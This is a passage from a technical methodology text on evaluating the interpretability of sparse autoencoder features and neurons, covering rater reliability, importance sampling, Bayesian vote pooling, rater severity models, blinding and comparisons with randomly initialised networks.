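$$\rho_k = \frac{k\rho_1}{1 + (k-1)\rho_1}$$

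If a single rating has a reliability of 0.30, the average of three ratings has a reliability of 0.56, five 0.68 and nine 0.79. It takes ten raters to pass 0.80 and 21 to reach 0.90. If a single rating has a reliability of 0.60, only three raters are needed to pass 0.80, so improving the rubric or the examples can be cheaper than hiring more raters.

The formula assumes that each new rating has independent error. In the example with one shared page, that assumption doesn't hold for reliability across pages. Even with unlimited raters, the reliability couldn't exceed 0.30/0.50, or 0.60, so reaching 0.80 would require showing more inputs.

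### More features or more raters

Collecting ten ratings per feature seems demanding, and the Gated SAE study collected only one. Whether one was too few depends on what the scores are for.

Suppose a laboratory can afford 150 ratings and wants the average score of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). The variance between features is 0.3 and all the errors together have a variance of 0.7. If $n$ features get $m$ ratings each, the variance of the average is

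$$\frac{0.3}{n} + \frac{0.7}{nm}$$

Rating 150 features once each gives a variance of 1/150, or 0.0067, and a standard error of 0.08. Rating 50 features three times each gives a variance of 0.3/50 + 0.7/150, or 0.0107, and a standard error of 0.10. Another rating of an old feature reduces only the error in the ratings, while a rating of a new feature also reduces the error from sampling features. To match the first design with three ratings per feature, the laboratory would need 80 features and 240 ratings.

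This calculation treats all the errors as independent, but a rater's severity affects every score they give. If five people each rate 30 features and severity has a variance of 0.1, severity alone contributes 0.1/5, or 0.02, to the variance of the average. That is three times the 0.0067 we just calculated, and having the same five people rate more features wouldn't reduce it. Severity cancels out in a comparison of two SAEs if every rater scores equal numbers of features from both. A study that measures how interpretable one SAE is on an absolute scale needs more raters, because severity doesn't cancel out.

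Rating each feature only once is a poor design for deciding which individual features to trust. Each score would have a reliability of 0.30, so many top-ranked features would be there by luck. It would be better to use the same 150 ratings to rate 15 features ten times each, even though 15 features would give only a very rough idea of the SAE as a whole.

Single coverage also makes it impossible to measure agreement, which can be fixed by rating some of the features twice. Rating 90 features once and 30 twice takes the same 150 ratings as rating 150 features once, and raises the variance of the average only from 0.0067 to 0.0076. The 30 pairs would estimate a reliability of 0.30 with a standard error of about 0.17, which is too rough to distinguish 0.3 from 0.5 but enough to distinguish it from 0.8. Even this estimate would have given readers of the Gated SAE study much more information about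 agreement than they have now.

The features that more than one rater scores should be a random sample of all the features. A deliberately varied set, like the one Liu and colleagues used, would make reliability look higher than it is for the SAE as a whole.

### Inputs from the whole activation range

The number of inputs is a bigger problem for studies that ask whether a description fits a unit. Many of them show raters a description and the inputs that activate the unit most strongly, then ask whether they match. If we treat the description as a prediction of when the unit is active, this measures recall (the share of strongly activating inputs that fit the description) but not precision (the share of inputs fitting the description that activate the unit).

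A hypothetical neuron responds to mountain goats, which appear in 20 of 1,000 images, while 400 of the images show some animal. On the neuron's strongest inputs, "mountain goat" and "animal" both score 100%. But across all 1,000 images, the correlation between the neuron's on-off response and the presence of the concept is 1 for "mountain goat" and 0.17 for "animal". The vaguer description is wrong about 380 images, none of which would appear on a page of top examples.

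Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues used this correlation in *Beyond Top Activations* (2026) to compare automated methods of describing neurons in image networks. They had presented an earlier version as *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025). Their raters saw a description and 15 images at a time and selected the images that contained the concept. The raters labelled images, as in the food study, rather than judging the neuron, and the researchers compared the labels with the neuron's activations.

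Labelling every image is too expensive for large studies. Labelling all 50,000 images in the dataset for a single description would cost about $600, so a study of a few thousand neurons could cost around $1 million. A random sample would cost less, but it is likely to miss rare concepts. If a concept appears in 50 of the 50,000 images, a random sample of 180 has an 84% chance of containing none of them.

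Oikarinen and colleagues therefore used importance sampling, which picks the informative images more often and then gives each of them less weight. The correlation is an average over images of $\bar a_i \bar c_i$, where $\bar a_i$ is the neuron's activation on image $i$ and $\bar c_i$ is the concept label, both rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If a scheme draws image $i$ with probability $q_i$ when ordinary random sampling would have drawn it with probability $p_i$, the estimate from $n$ draws is

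$$\hat\rho = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \text{ drawn}} \frac{p_i}{q_i}\,\bar a_i \bar c_i$$

Suppose the scheme draws each of the 50 rare images 200 times as often as usual. A sample of 180 will then contain about 36 of them, and each will count for 1/200 of its usual weight, so the estimate will still be right on average. The estimate will also vary much less from sample to sample.

The best scheme makes $q_i$ proportional to the size of $\bar a_i \bar c_i$, but nobody knows the labels before the study. The researchers replaced them with estimates from SigLIP, a network trained to match images with text. They also drew a fifth of the sample at random from all the images, so that every image had some chance of appearing even if SigLIP missed the concept, and no image counted for more than five times its ordinary weight. The method needed about one-thirteenth as many images as random sampling for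 the same accuracy.

This saving depends heavily on the concept. Oikarinen and colleagues grouped 2,048 neurons by how well SigLIP could detect their concepts. For the roughly half of neurons where detection was almost perfect, the average error in the correlation from 180 images fell from 68% to 9%. Where detection was barely better than guessing, the error was 27% with either kind of sampling. A feature like A/1/1544, which responds to base64 strings that encode text, would probably belong in the second group, because an inexpensive model is unlikely to recognise a pattern that most people can't.

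Researchers without a guiding model can choose inputs according to the feature's own activations. In a simulation, sampling images in proportion to the squared activation worked less well than using SigLIP but far better than random sampling. SAE feature activations are always available, so this may be the more useful method for text.

### Pooling unreliable votes

The online workers in this study made mistakes on about 23% of the images, an error rate that is very damaging for rare concepts. Of the 1,000 images, 20 show mountain goats. One rater would correctly select about 15 of these and wrongly select about 225 other images. Even if "mountain goat" describes the neuron perfectly, the neuron's correlation with this rater's labels would be 0.18. A rater who made no mistakes would have produced almost the same score for the broader description "animal".

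Labelling more images would not help, because each new batch would contain the same proportion of mistakes. The usual solution is to ask several people and take a majority vote. With three raters, the expected correlation rises only to 0.29, because images without goats so far outnumber those with goats that two mistaken votes out of three are still common.

Bayesian pooling takes the rarity into account. Let $\beta$ be the probability that the concept is present before anyone votes and $\eta$ the probability that a rater is wrong. If there are $y$ yes votes and $n$ no votes, the odds that the concept is present are

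$$\frac{\beta}{1-\beta}\left(\frac{1-\eta}{\eta}\right)^{y-n}$$

With $\beta = 0.05$ and $\eta = 0.23$, the odds that the concept is present start at 1 to 19, and each yes vote multiplies them by 0.77/0.23, or about 3.3. One yes vote makes the probability 15%, two make it 37% and three make it 66%. A no vote cancels a yes vote, so two yes votes and one no vote leave the probability at 15%, although a majority vote would count the concept as present. Using these probabilities as labels gives a correlation of 0.45 for the mountain goats, compared with 0.29 for the majority vote on the same answers.

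The calculation assumes that raters make mistakes independently, but this study's results suggest that they don't. In a trial with ten neurons, 600 images per neuron and nine raters per image, Fleiss' kappa was 0.395. If each rater had an independent 23% chance of being wrong on every image, kappa could be at most (1 − 2 × 0.23)², or 0.29. The raters agreed more than that, so many of them must have got some of the same images wrong.

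Oikarinen and colleagues also tried a model in which the error rate varies from image to image, with an average of 23%. With the distribution they fitted and the same 5% prior, I would expect one, two and three yes votes to be worth

15%, 26% and 36%. The third vote adds much less than before, because three people may all have fallen for the same misleading image. This model did slightly worse than the simple one, possibly because even nine votes are too few to tell which images are misleading. Any prior from 2% to 20% worked well. The pooled values are therefore useful as weights in a correlation, but a researcher shouldn't read "66%" as the real chance that the image contains the concept.

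SigLIP can also supply a separate prior for each image instead of a flat 5%. Pooling cut the number of ratings needed by a factor of about three and, together with importance sampling, cut the study's cost by a factor of about 40.

### Images or raters

With a fixed budget, collecting more votes per image means using fewer images. Oikarinen and colleagues found that it was best to use few raters per image when the budget was small and more when it was large. This makes sense if most of the error in a small study comes from an unlucky choice of images. A large study has already averaged out that error, but the raters' mistakes remain.

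They chose to use 180 images with three raters each. At 0.4 cents a vote, this cost $2.16 per description, or $2,160 for 1,000 pairs of a neuron and a description. The older approach would have cost about $90,000. The pairs came from five methods applied to 100 neurons in each of two networks, ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B-16. Based on the trial, the expected error in each correlation was about 25% with the flat prior and 20% with SigLIP's. These errors are too large to judge a single description with much confidence, but averages over 100 neurons are more precise.

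Linear Explanations had the highest average correlation with SigLIP's prior, at 0.21, and is the only one of the five methods designed to fit the whole activation range. CLIP-Dissect was second with 0.15. MAIA and DnD, which both use language models, came last with 0.11 and 0.10. Oikarinen and colleagues attribute these two methods' low scores partly to their focus on the most strongly activating images, which leads to descriptions that are too specific.

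The size of Linear Explanations' lead is less certain than the order of the methods. The version in this study uses a SigLIP model to find its descriptions, so a prior from SigLIP could favour it. With the flat prior, which relies on people alone, it still came first in both networks, but its lead over CLIP-Dissect was no longer statistically significant (p = .06 and .43). But SigLIP's prior more than doubled the scores of both Linear Explanations and MAIA on ViT-B-16, and MAIA relies on GPT-4o, so favouritism is not the only possible explanation for the larger lead.

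A separate test gives the ranking some support. For each category in three other sets of images, the researchers picked the ResNet-50 neuron whose description was closest to the category's name, then measured how well it detected that category. Linear Explanations found the best neurons on average in all three sets. On photographs of places, though, it led CLIP-Dissect by only 0.727 to 0.726, and DnD beat INVERT, which had scored higher in the main study.

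Even the best average, 0.21, is low. This is partly because raters make mistakes, as the mountain goat example shows, but Linear Explanations still scored only 0.24 and 0.30 on the two networks in a fully automated version of the test. The neurons are probably a bigger reason. One in ResNet-50 responds to both trains and invertebrates, so no single concept could describe it well. Several in ViT-B-16, however, had descriptions with correlations above 0.5. SAE features might score higher, but this study didn't include any.

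The trial also gives a rare estimate of when human raters are worth paying for. SigLIP alone was about as accurate as 800 human votes per description, or as 100 human votes combined with a prior from SigLIP. Human votes alone were the most accurate option only above about 1,000 per description. The answer key consisted of ordinary image categories, which suit SigLIP well, so people would probably need fewer votes to beat it on more obscure concepts.

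### Estimating each rater's severity or error rate

The pooling rule applies the same error rate to every rater. If some raters are much more accurate than others, and they rate enough of the same items, a model can estimate how their error rates differ.

For scores on a scale, a common choice is the many-facet Rasch model. The original Rasch model comes from educational testing and predicts whether a student will answer a question correctly from the student's ability and the question's difficulty. The many-facet version adds the severity of whoever marks the answer. For features, with $\theta_f$ as the feature's quality and $\lambda_r$ as the rater's severity, the probability of a "yes" is

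$$P(\text{yes}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_f - \lambda_r)}}$$

For scales with more than two points, the model adds one extra parameter for each step. If a lenient rater has a severity of 0 and a strict one has a severity of 1, they would say yes 73% and 50% of the time for a feature with a quality of 1, and 98% and 95% of the time for an excellent feature with a quality of 4. Strictness matters much less for the excellent feature, but subtracting each rater's average would apply the same correction to both.

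The model can also put raters on one scale even if they scored different features, as long as shared features link them. If rater 1 shares some features with rater 2, and rater 2 shares others with rater 3, then raters 1 and 3 can be compared. But the model assumes that a strict rater is equally strict about every feature. A single severity value can't describe someone who overlooks grammatical patterns and so is strict only about grammatical features. The model will at least fit that person's scores badly, which signals the problem.

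For categories, the Dawid–Skene model estimates how often each rater makes each kind of mistake, without an answer key:

1. Start with a provisional answer for every item, such as the majority vote.
2. Compare each rater's votes with these answers to estimate the rater's error rates.
3. Use the error rates to work out a new probability for each answer, so that reliable raters count for more.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the results stop changing.

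Suppose one rater is wrong 10% of the time and two others are wrong 40% of the time. The first rater says a feature is unclear and the other two say it is clear. If both answers were equally likely beforehand, the probability of getting these ratings is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036 if the feature is clear and 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 if it is unclear. The probability that the feature is clear is therefore 0.036/0.180, or 20%, so the first rater's answer outweighs the other two.

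But the model estimates each rater's accuracy only from agreement among raters. If most raters look only at the strongest examples and one checks the whole range, the careful rater will often be alone in rejecting a feature. The model will then overestimate that rater's error rate and give their ratings less weight. Including a few items with known answers helps prevent this, and such items are easy to make for features because the answers can be taken from the activations.

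### Recruiting raters

Oikarinen and colleagues hired people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Workers needed more than 10,000 approved tasks and an approval rate above 98%. They earned 5 cents per page of 15 images. The researchers estimated that each page would take 15 seconds, or one second per image, which works out to about $12 an hour.

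Despite the screening, agreement in the main study was low, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.27 for ResNet-50 and 0.19 for ViT-B-16. This was partly due to carelessness, but some of the images and descriptions were also ambiguous. For example, one description from MAIA read "Undetermined Selectivity", which no rater could match to particular images.

When three of the paper's authors labelled 150 images for each of the ten trial neurons, their kappa was 0.774. If their mistakes were independent, that implies an error rate of at most 6%. With a 5% prior, a single yes vote from such a rater would raise the probability to about 45%, which is higher than two yes votes from the online workers would raise it. An expert could therefore cost twice as much per vote and still be better value. But colleagues who designed a task together may make the same mistakes, in which case kappa would overstate their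 accuracy.

Whether a study needs expert raters depends on the features. Borowski and colleagues found no clear difference between lay people and experts on image units. But few online workers would recognise HTTP requests or Scheme code, and a feature they can't read will look like noise to them. Oikarinen and colleagues note that their results may favour simple descriptions for this reason. A sensible compromise is to have ordinary raters flag features whose inputs they don't understand, then send those to a specialist.

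### Practice, attention checks and blinding

Practice rounds help most in performance tasks, where raters can learn from the correct answers. Direct ratings have no correct answers, so the feedback can only be the researchers' opinion. Training raters on that feedback will raise agreement whether or not the opinion is right. For example, if researchers teach raters to ignore weak activations, everyone will agree that the cats-and-invoices feature is clear. It therefore helps to have raters score a few features before the training as well, and to report both results. Features used for practice should stay out of the main study.

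An attention check is an item that any careful person would get right, such as a page on which every passage is in Arabic and the question is whether the passages share a script. With four yes-or-no checks, someone who guesses passes all of them one time in 16. A careful rater who slips on 2% of such items passes all four 92% of the time, so requiring a perfect score also removes about one careful rater in 13. Allowing one mistake would keep nearly all the careful raters but let through five guessers in 16.

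Excluding people because they disagree with the majority is much riskier. It guarantees higher agreement, and it could remove the one person who noticed that a base64 feature responds to encoded text. Researchers should set the exclusion rules before they see the scores and report how many answers those rules removed. In Zimmermann and colleagues' study of nine image networks, more than 40% of responses failed at least one quality check.

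Blinding means hiding from raters which method produced a feature and which result the researchers hope for. Raters may still recognize the method without labels, since SAE features and neurons can look different. For example, a neuron that is active on half of the tokens is recognizable by its shading. Researchers can test the blinding by asking raters at the end to guess where each feature came from. If they are right about 50 times in 100, the blinding probably worked, while 65 correct guesses would be strong evidence that it failed. Showing the same number of highlighted tokens for every unit removes one clue. Researchers can also include sham features made of unrelated inputs to identify raters who find a pattern in anything.

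Raters should also score alone before any discussion. Discussion can correct oversights, such as when one rater points out that a string is base64, but it also spreads errors between raters. If four raters' errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.5 after a discussion, their average is only as precise as that of 4/(1 + 3 × 0.5), or 1.6, independent raters. Keeping the scores from both before and after the discussion solves this, because the first set measures agreement and the second may be the better guide to the features.

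### Workers who use language models

Online workers may also use a language model to do the task. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023) asked Mechanical Turk workers to summarise research abstracts. They estimated from keystrokes and a classifier for machine-written text that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model. This was one small study of a writing task, and the figure could be quite different for other tasks and today's models.

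Writing feature descriptions is similar work, so raters are probably just as tempted to use a language model for it. They have less to gain from automating image selection at one second per image, although software that operates a web browser could do that too. Ordinary attention checks offer little protection, because a language model can easily tell whether passages share a script.

Agreement figures make it hard to tell when workers have used a language model to write their descriptions. If two workers paste the same page into the same model, they will probably submit nearly the same description, and researchers will count this as agreement between two people. To check for this, researchers can log pasted text and the time spent on each page, or compare the descriptions with those that common models produce from the same examples. They can also have a few people do the task under supervision.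 If the supervised group's descriptions vary much more than the online group's, the online agreement may come from the workers' use of models rather than their own judgment.

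## When raters agree for the wrong reasons

Agreement can be misleading even when no rater has used a language model, because careful people can agree and still be wrong. "The raters agree" supports "the feature is interpretable" only if several other things are true:

1. The raters judged independently.
2. The display would not have produced the same agreement on its own.
3. The inputs on the page represent everything that activates the feature.
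4. The description that the raters share predicts new inputs.
5. The pattern comes from what the network learned, and not only from the data.

A study can fail on any of these and still report a kappa of 0.9. The last one matters only for claims about the network, because a feature that responds to the word "nature" is easy to understand whether or not training produced it.

### Independence and sham features

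Raters who never speak to each other can still make the same mistakes. Suppose two raters each see a pattern in 20% of pages that contain none. If their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong on 4% of those pages. If their mistakes have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because both look only for a shared topic, both will be wrong on 12%.

Researchers can estimate how often two raters agree on a pattern that isn't there by mixing sham features in with the real ones and counting how many of the shams both raters say have a pattern. A high rate would mean that the raters share a bias or that the display leads them to see patterns.

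How strongly agreement indicates a real feature also depends on how often raters find patterns in sham pages. Suppose half of the features in a study are real, and both raters find a pattern in 80% of the real ones and 10% of the others. When both find a pattern, the probability that the feature is real is 0.40/(0.40 + 0.05), or 89%. If a misleading display made both raters find patterns in 60% of the other features, the probability would fall to 0.40/(0.40 + 0.30), or 57%, even though they still found patterns in 80% of the real ones.

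### Patterns that change with the dataset

The choice of text collection can also mislead careful raters. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi et al., 2021) found that single neurons in BERT, a language model from Google, and directions that combine several neurons can seem to encode one simple concept when they actually encode something far more complex. The paper attributes this illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's activations and partly to common text collections covering only narrow slices of possible English. In an invented example of how these two causes could combine, each kind of sentence has a position given by the activations of two neurons, and a randomly chosen direction is 0.8 times the first activation plus 0.6 times the second.

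| Collection | Kind of sentence | Position | Neuron 1 | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online questions | Cricket | (5, 1) | 5 | 4.6 |
| Online questions | Cooking | (1, 4) | 1 | 3.2 |
| Encyclopedia | Rivers | (4, 2) | 4 | 4.4 |
| Encyclopedia | Battles | (3, 5) | 3 | 5.4 |

Raters will agree that neuron 1 detects cricket if they see its strongest examples from the online questions, or rivers if they see those from the encyclopedia. Both answers are wrong because the neuron responds to some extent to everything in the table. The random direction looks just as coherent, with top examples about cricket in one collection and battles in the other.

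Bolukbasi and colleagues showed that real neurons in BERT can also have different activation patterns in different datasets. Drawing examples from the whole activation range is not enough to prevent this illusion if they all come from one dataset, because any sentences the dataset lacks will be missing from every part of the range.

Using a more varied collection should help. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that its results may avoid the illusion because they come from the Pile, which combines many smaller datasets, and because the strongest examples for each neuron came from at least two of them. But it concedes that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its maximum in only one kind of text. In the invented example, pooling the two collections would still leave cricket at the top for neuron 1, and a page of ten examples might not include any about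 rivers.

### Whether the description predicts new inputs

Raters can agree on a description that fits every example they saw but poorly predicts which new inputs will activate the feature. For example, Tian and colleagues found 82 features that looked clear but fired on half or fewer of the new texts written to resemble their examples. They call the share of such texts that activate a feature its sensitivity.

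Some of the 82 features may have low sensitivity by chance, because each was tested on only ten new texts. If all 1,347 high-scoring features fired on 80% of similar texts, we would still expect about 44 of them to fire on five or fewer of the ten. But we would expect almost none to fire on two or fewer, and 23 did. So some features that look clear do miss most similar inputs, though we can't tell from this study exactly how common they are.

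The human check is convincing but small. Raters found that the failed texts looked almost as much like a feature's examples as real ones did. The check covered 62 failed texts and 24 real examples, so the difference between the two groups has a margin of error of about 18 points. Tian and colleagues also mixed in 16 texts written for other features, and the raters called every one unrelated or only weakly related. This shows that the raters were paying attention, but the test was easy because a text written for a random other feature will usually be about something else. Texts that almost match the feature would have tested the raters' judgement better.

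Feature absorption is one known cause of low sensitivity. Training penalizes a sparse autoencoder (SAE) for active features, so if it has one feature for mathematics and another for algebra, it can reduce the penalty by using only the algebra feature on algebra texts. If 60 of 100 mathematical passages are about algebra, the mathematics feature fires only on the other 40. Raters who see that feature's page will agree on "mathematics", which is right for every example shown, but the description will correctly predict activation for only 40% of mathematical passages.

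Larger dictionaries may make this worse. Across seven kinds of SAE, average sensitivity fell as the number of features grew, while earlier work had found that automated interpretability scores rise with dictionary size. Someone who looked only at those scores would conclude that the features were getting better.

### Whether the pattern comes from the model or the data

An SAE might find sensible features because the network learned them, or because the text already contained patterns that any network would pass along. To test which, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries of each weight matrix in their one-layer model, which kept the weights but destroyed the order training had given them. They trained an SAE on the shuffled network. Many of its features fired on a single token, such as "span", "file" or "nature". Others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of familiar contexts such as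 code, and the researchers couldn't find interpretations of these that made much sense. They concluded that training had created structure beyond that in the data.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of those models with random weights. For 100 features from each SAE, another language model wrote a description of the feature and then used it to judge whether marked tokens activated the feature. In many settings, features from the random networks scored about as well as those from the trained ones. Scores fell to near chance only in a control where a token's input vector was new random noise each time the token appeared.

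That control suggests where the patterns come from. If $\mathbf{z}$ lists which of many possible tokens is present, nearly all its entries are zero. The network's input is $\mathbf{x} = D\mathbf{z}$, where each column of $D$ is one token's vector. A layer with random weights $W$ turns this into

$$W\mathbf{x} = (WD)\mathbf{z}$$

The directions have changed from the columns of $D$ to those of $WD$, but $\mathbf{z}$ is still the same sparse vector. An SAE can therefore recover a feature for "nature" from an untrained network. Real networks also contain nonlinear steps, but small simulations by Heap and colleagues suggest that random networks with such steps preserve this sparsity and may increase it.

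The two studies conflict less than they seem to, mainly because they treat single-token features differently. A feature that fires on every "nature" token and nothing else is easy to name and predict, so it should get a nearly perfect automated score. Bricken and colleagues saw such features but did not count them as evidence of learned structure. Suppose a random network's SAE has 80 single-token features that score 1 and 20 meaningless ones that score 0.5. Its average is 0.90, the same as that of a trained network whose features are all abstract and all score 0.90.

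Heap and colleagues found evidence of such a difference by measuring how widely each feature's activation is spread over tokens. If $p_t$ is the share of the activation that falls on token $t$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \ln p_t$$

The entropy is 0 for a feature that fires on one token and ln 10, or about 2.3, for one that fires equally on ten. In trained networks, entropy rose in later layers. In random networks, it tended to be lower and did not rise in the same way. The noise control also had high entropy, so high entropy alone is not a good sign. But high entropy together with an accurate description would be hard to get from a random network that merely passes its input along.

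The studies also used different networks. Bricken and colleagues had a one-layer model, and Heap and colleagues report a wider gap between trained and random networks in their own smaller models. Another possible reason is that Heap and colleagues took activations from the residual stream, the running total that carries each token's vector through the network, where single tokens should be easy to recover. Bricken and colleagues also knew they were looking at a random network, which may have made them less willing to see patterns.

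### Later comparisons with random networks

*SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for SAEs, compared a trained Pythia model with a randomly initialised one. Automated interpretability scores were only slightly higher for the trained model. Most tests that use labelled concepts showed a clear gap between the two, but part of it comes from the models themselves. Classifiers that read the activations without an SAE were 94% accurate on the trained model and 84% on the random one.

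Researchers can also check whether a feature comes back when they train the SAE again from a different random start. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found that features from a randomly initialised GPT-2 could get high automated scores but did not recur between runs. Recurrence is therefore useful extra evidence for a feature, but failure to recur is weaker evidence against one, because the study also found unstable features in the trained network.

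The clearest evidence that training matters comes from *The Signs Were Always There* (2026), which searched for features in the raw dimensions of three language models instead of using an SAE. In randomly initialised versions of the same models, 600 attempts produced one candidate, which fired on unrelated tokens such as "widely", "itched" and "installed". The study attributes the weak patterns that remained to similarities between input vectors that survive random weights, much as in the equation above. The search counted only features above a minimum score, so an SAE might find more in the random models.

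In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained network and randomized parts of the SAE instead. In their "soft-frozen" version, each feature's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. This version had an average automated interpretability score of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary SAE.

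This control is less random than it sounds. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to some useful direction at right angles to that starting point, whereas two random directions in this 2,304-dimensional network typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Training could also change the encoder, which determines when each feature fires. When the researchers froze the encoder's directions at random values, only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7. So the study gives good evidence that high scores don't require fully learned directions, but much weaker evidence that random features are as clear as learned ones.

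Such a control can change what a finding means without overturning it. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) used an SAE to detect changes that fine-tuning had made to a model, then repeated the analysis with random directions instead of the SAE's directions. The changes were just as easy to detect. The paper therefore concludes that the detection method works, but that the result is not evidence about the SAE's features.

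Nearly all these scores came from language models, so they don't show whether people would be fooled in the same way. A direct test would have people rate features from trained and random networks side by side without knowing which was which. Raters should probably also see the tokens each feature promotes. Bricken and colleagues point out that an SAE learns from activations alone, so if a feature's effects on the output make sense, that must be a property of the model.

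*Position* (2026), a paper on why AI research should study the training process, still lists separating a network's computation from the structure of its data as an open problem.

### Choosing a control

Each control removes a different source of real structure, so agreement on one kind of fake feature doesn't mean the same as agreement on another:

| What raters see | What the control removes | What agreement on it would suggest |
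|---|---|---|
| Random inputs with random highlights | Any link between the inputs | Raters or the display create patterns |
| The strongest inputs for a random direction | The choice of direction | Selecting the strongest inputs creates patterns |
| Features from a network with random weights | What the network learned | The data are enough to create patterns |
| Features from a partly random SAE | Some of what the SAE learned | Clear features don't need a fully trained SAE |

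Unlike these controls, features planted in synthetic data have a known correct answer. Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activations, each a list of 100 numbers, from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time. They tested whether four kinds of SAE could find the directions. When some directions were much more common than others, as is likely in real networks, three of the four kinds recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, and those were mainly the most common ones. These three still explained about 71% of the variance. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43% of the directions.

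These failures may depend on how hard the problem is. Korznikov and colleagues used 32 directions per dimension and noted that earlier tests typically used about two. In simulations by Heap and colleagues, SAEs recovered planted features almost perfectly when the SAEs had enough features and the right sparsity penalty.

Artificial activations give raters nothing to read, so researchers need to test raters with planted rules instead. They could build a page for a feature that activates on both cats and invoices, and mix it in with the pages for real features. If every rater writes "cats", they have agreed on a wrong answer, and the researchers know that the display hid the invoices.

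### Comparing features with annotated concepts

Real images can also supply an answer key if people have already marked what they show. Klotz and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, trained SAEs on the outputs of two image networks and looked for features that matched marked attributes of birds, such as a spotted breast, or objects in everyday scenes. They scored each match with $F_1$, which combines precision (the share of activating images that have the attribute) and recall (the share of images with the attribute that activate the feature):

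$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

If 100 images show a spotted breast and a feature fires on 60 of them and on 20 other images, precision is 0.75, recall is 0.60 and $F_1$ is 0.67. One attribute could match up to three features together, because SAEs often split a concept across several features. Larger dictionaries produce more good matches by chance, so the researchers also subtracted an untrained SAE's score.

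Even a good match could be a coincidence. If most birds with spotted breasts in a dataset stand on grass, a grass feature will match "spotted breast" quite well. Klotz and colleagues therefore used an image generator to change one attribute and leave the rest of the picture alone, for example by turning a plain breast into a spotted one. A real spotted-breast feature should switch on, and a grass feature should not. Their score is

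$$\Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}}$$

where each $\Delta$ is the share of image pairs in which the matched features switched on minus the share in which they switched off, for the attribute added or removed. If the features for added attributes switched on in 40% of pairs and off in 5%, and those for removed attributes switched on in 5% and off in 30%, the score would be 0.35 + 0.25, or 0.60.

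The score was close to zero for untrained SAEs and random activations, but a popular measure of how similar a feature's activating images are to one another was nearly the same for trained, untrained and random features. This suggests that coherence alone is weak evidence, at least when a computer measures it. For one kind of SAE, larger dictionaries matched the bird attributes better but responded less well to the edited images, so some of the extra matches were probably coincidences.

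Human raters can recognise a feature that represents something nobody thought to annotate, but a comparison with annotations can only count that feature as a failure.

### When raters disagree about a real feature

A poor match or low agreement can have causes unrelated to the feature, such as few raters knowing the subject. If one rater in ten would recognise what a feature responds to, such as base64 strings that encode text, there is a 73% chance that nobody on a panel of three would (0.9³ ≈ 0.73). Most panels would therefore agree on "no pattern", and raters on the other panels would probably disagree with each other.

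Automated raters also miss real patterns. Tian and colleagues examined features that fired reliably on new texts but had low interpretability scores. They found that most of these features seemed interpretable and that the low scores came mainly from noise in the automated test.

Raters can also describe the same pattern at different levels. Suppose three people see a page of owl passages, all set at night, and write "birds", "owls" and "night-time animals". A comparison of labels finds no agreement. But the descriptions make different predictions, so new inputs can show which is right:

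| New passage | "Birds" | "Owls" | "Night-time animals" | Feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pigeon at noon | Active | Inactive | Inactive | Inactive |
| A bat at midnight | Inactive | Inactive | Active | Inactive |
| An owl at noon | Active | Active | Inactive | Active |

The feature responds to owls, and raters disagreed because the page had no passages about pigeons, bats or daylight. Adding some would probably increase agreement more than adding raters would.

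The right level sometimes depends on the size of the dictionary. In small dictionaries, Bricken and colleagues found features that fired on every instance of a single token, such as a "P" at the start of a word, which seemed strange because the network had simpler ways to handle a single token. Larger dictionaries had many separate features for "P" in different contexts, each with different effects on the output. One rater might call the original feature trivial and another might suspect that it combined several, and both would be partly right. So a single-token feature doesn't prove that a network has learned nothing.

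### What else a score needs

Psychologists face the same problem with qualities such as anxiety, which no single outcome defines. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl argued that researchers should state what the quality should be related to, then check whether the scores show those relationships. If they don't, the test may be bad or the theory may be wrong.

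If ratings measure how clear a feature is, features with high ratings should be easier to predict on new inputs, and sham features should get low ratings. A feature's rating should not change much when the examples come from another collection of text. Ratings also should not depend on things unrelated to clarity, such as the number of highlighted words.

The psychologist Samuel Messick described two general ways a test can fail. Raters can agree perfectly despite either one. The test can leave out part of what it claims to measure, as when raters see only the examples that activate a feature most strongly. It can also measure something irrelevant, such as whether raters read Arabic.

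Checking the predictions takes some care with noise. The correlation between automated interpretability and sensitivity in the study by Tian and colleagues was only 0.24. That could mean that the two are nearly separate properties, or that both scores were noisy. If a score has a reliability of $\rho_x$ and the other has $\rho_y$, an observed correlation $r$ implies a correlation between the underlying properties of about

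$$\frac{r}{\sqrt{\rho_x \rho_y}}$$

If the reliabilities were 0.6 and 0.7, to take hypothetical values, correcting for them would raise the correlation from 0.24 to 0.37. The properties would still be far from identical, but noticeably more related than the uncorrected correlation suggests.

Messick also stressed that a score is valid for a particular use. A rating might be good enough for finding passages about a subject but not for choosing which features to change. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) tested the second use on GPT-2 Small in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*. The model had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", where the answer is "Mary". They calculated a direction for each relevant fact, such as which name was the answer, and compared these directions with SAE features.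 They then edited the features whose interpretations matched a fact, to see whether the output changed as expected.

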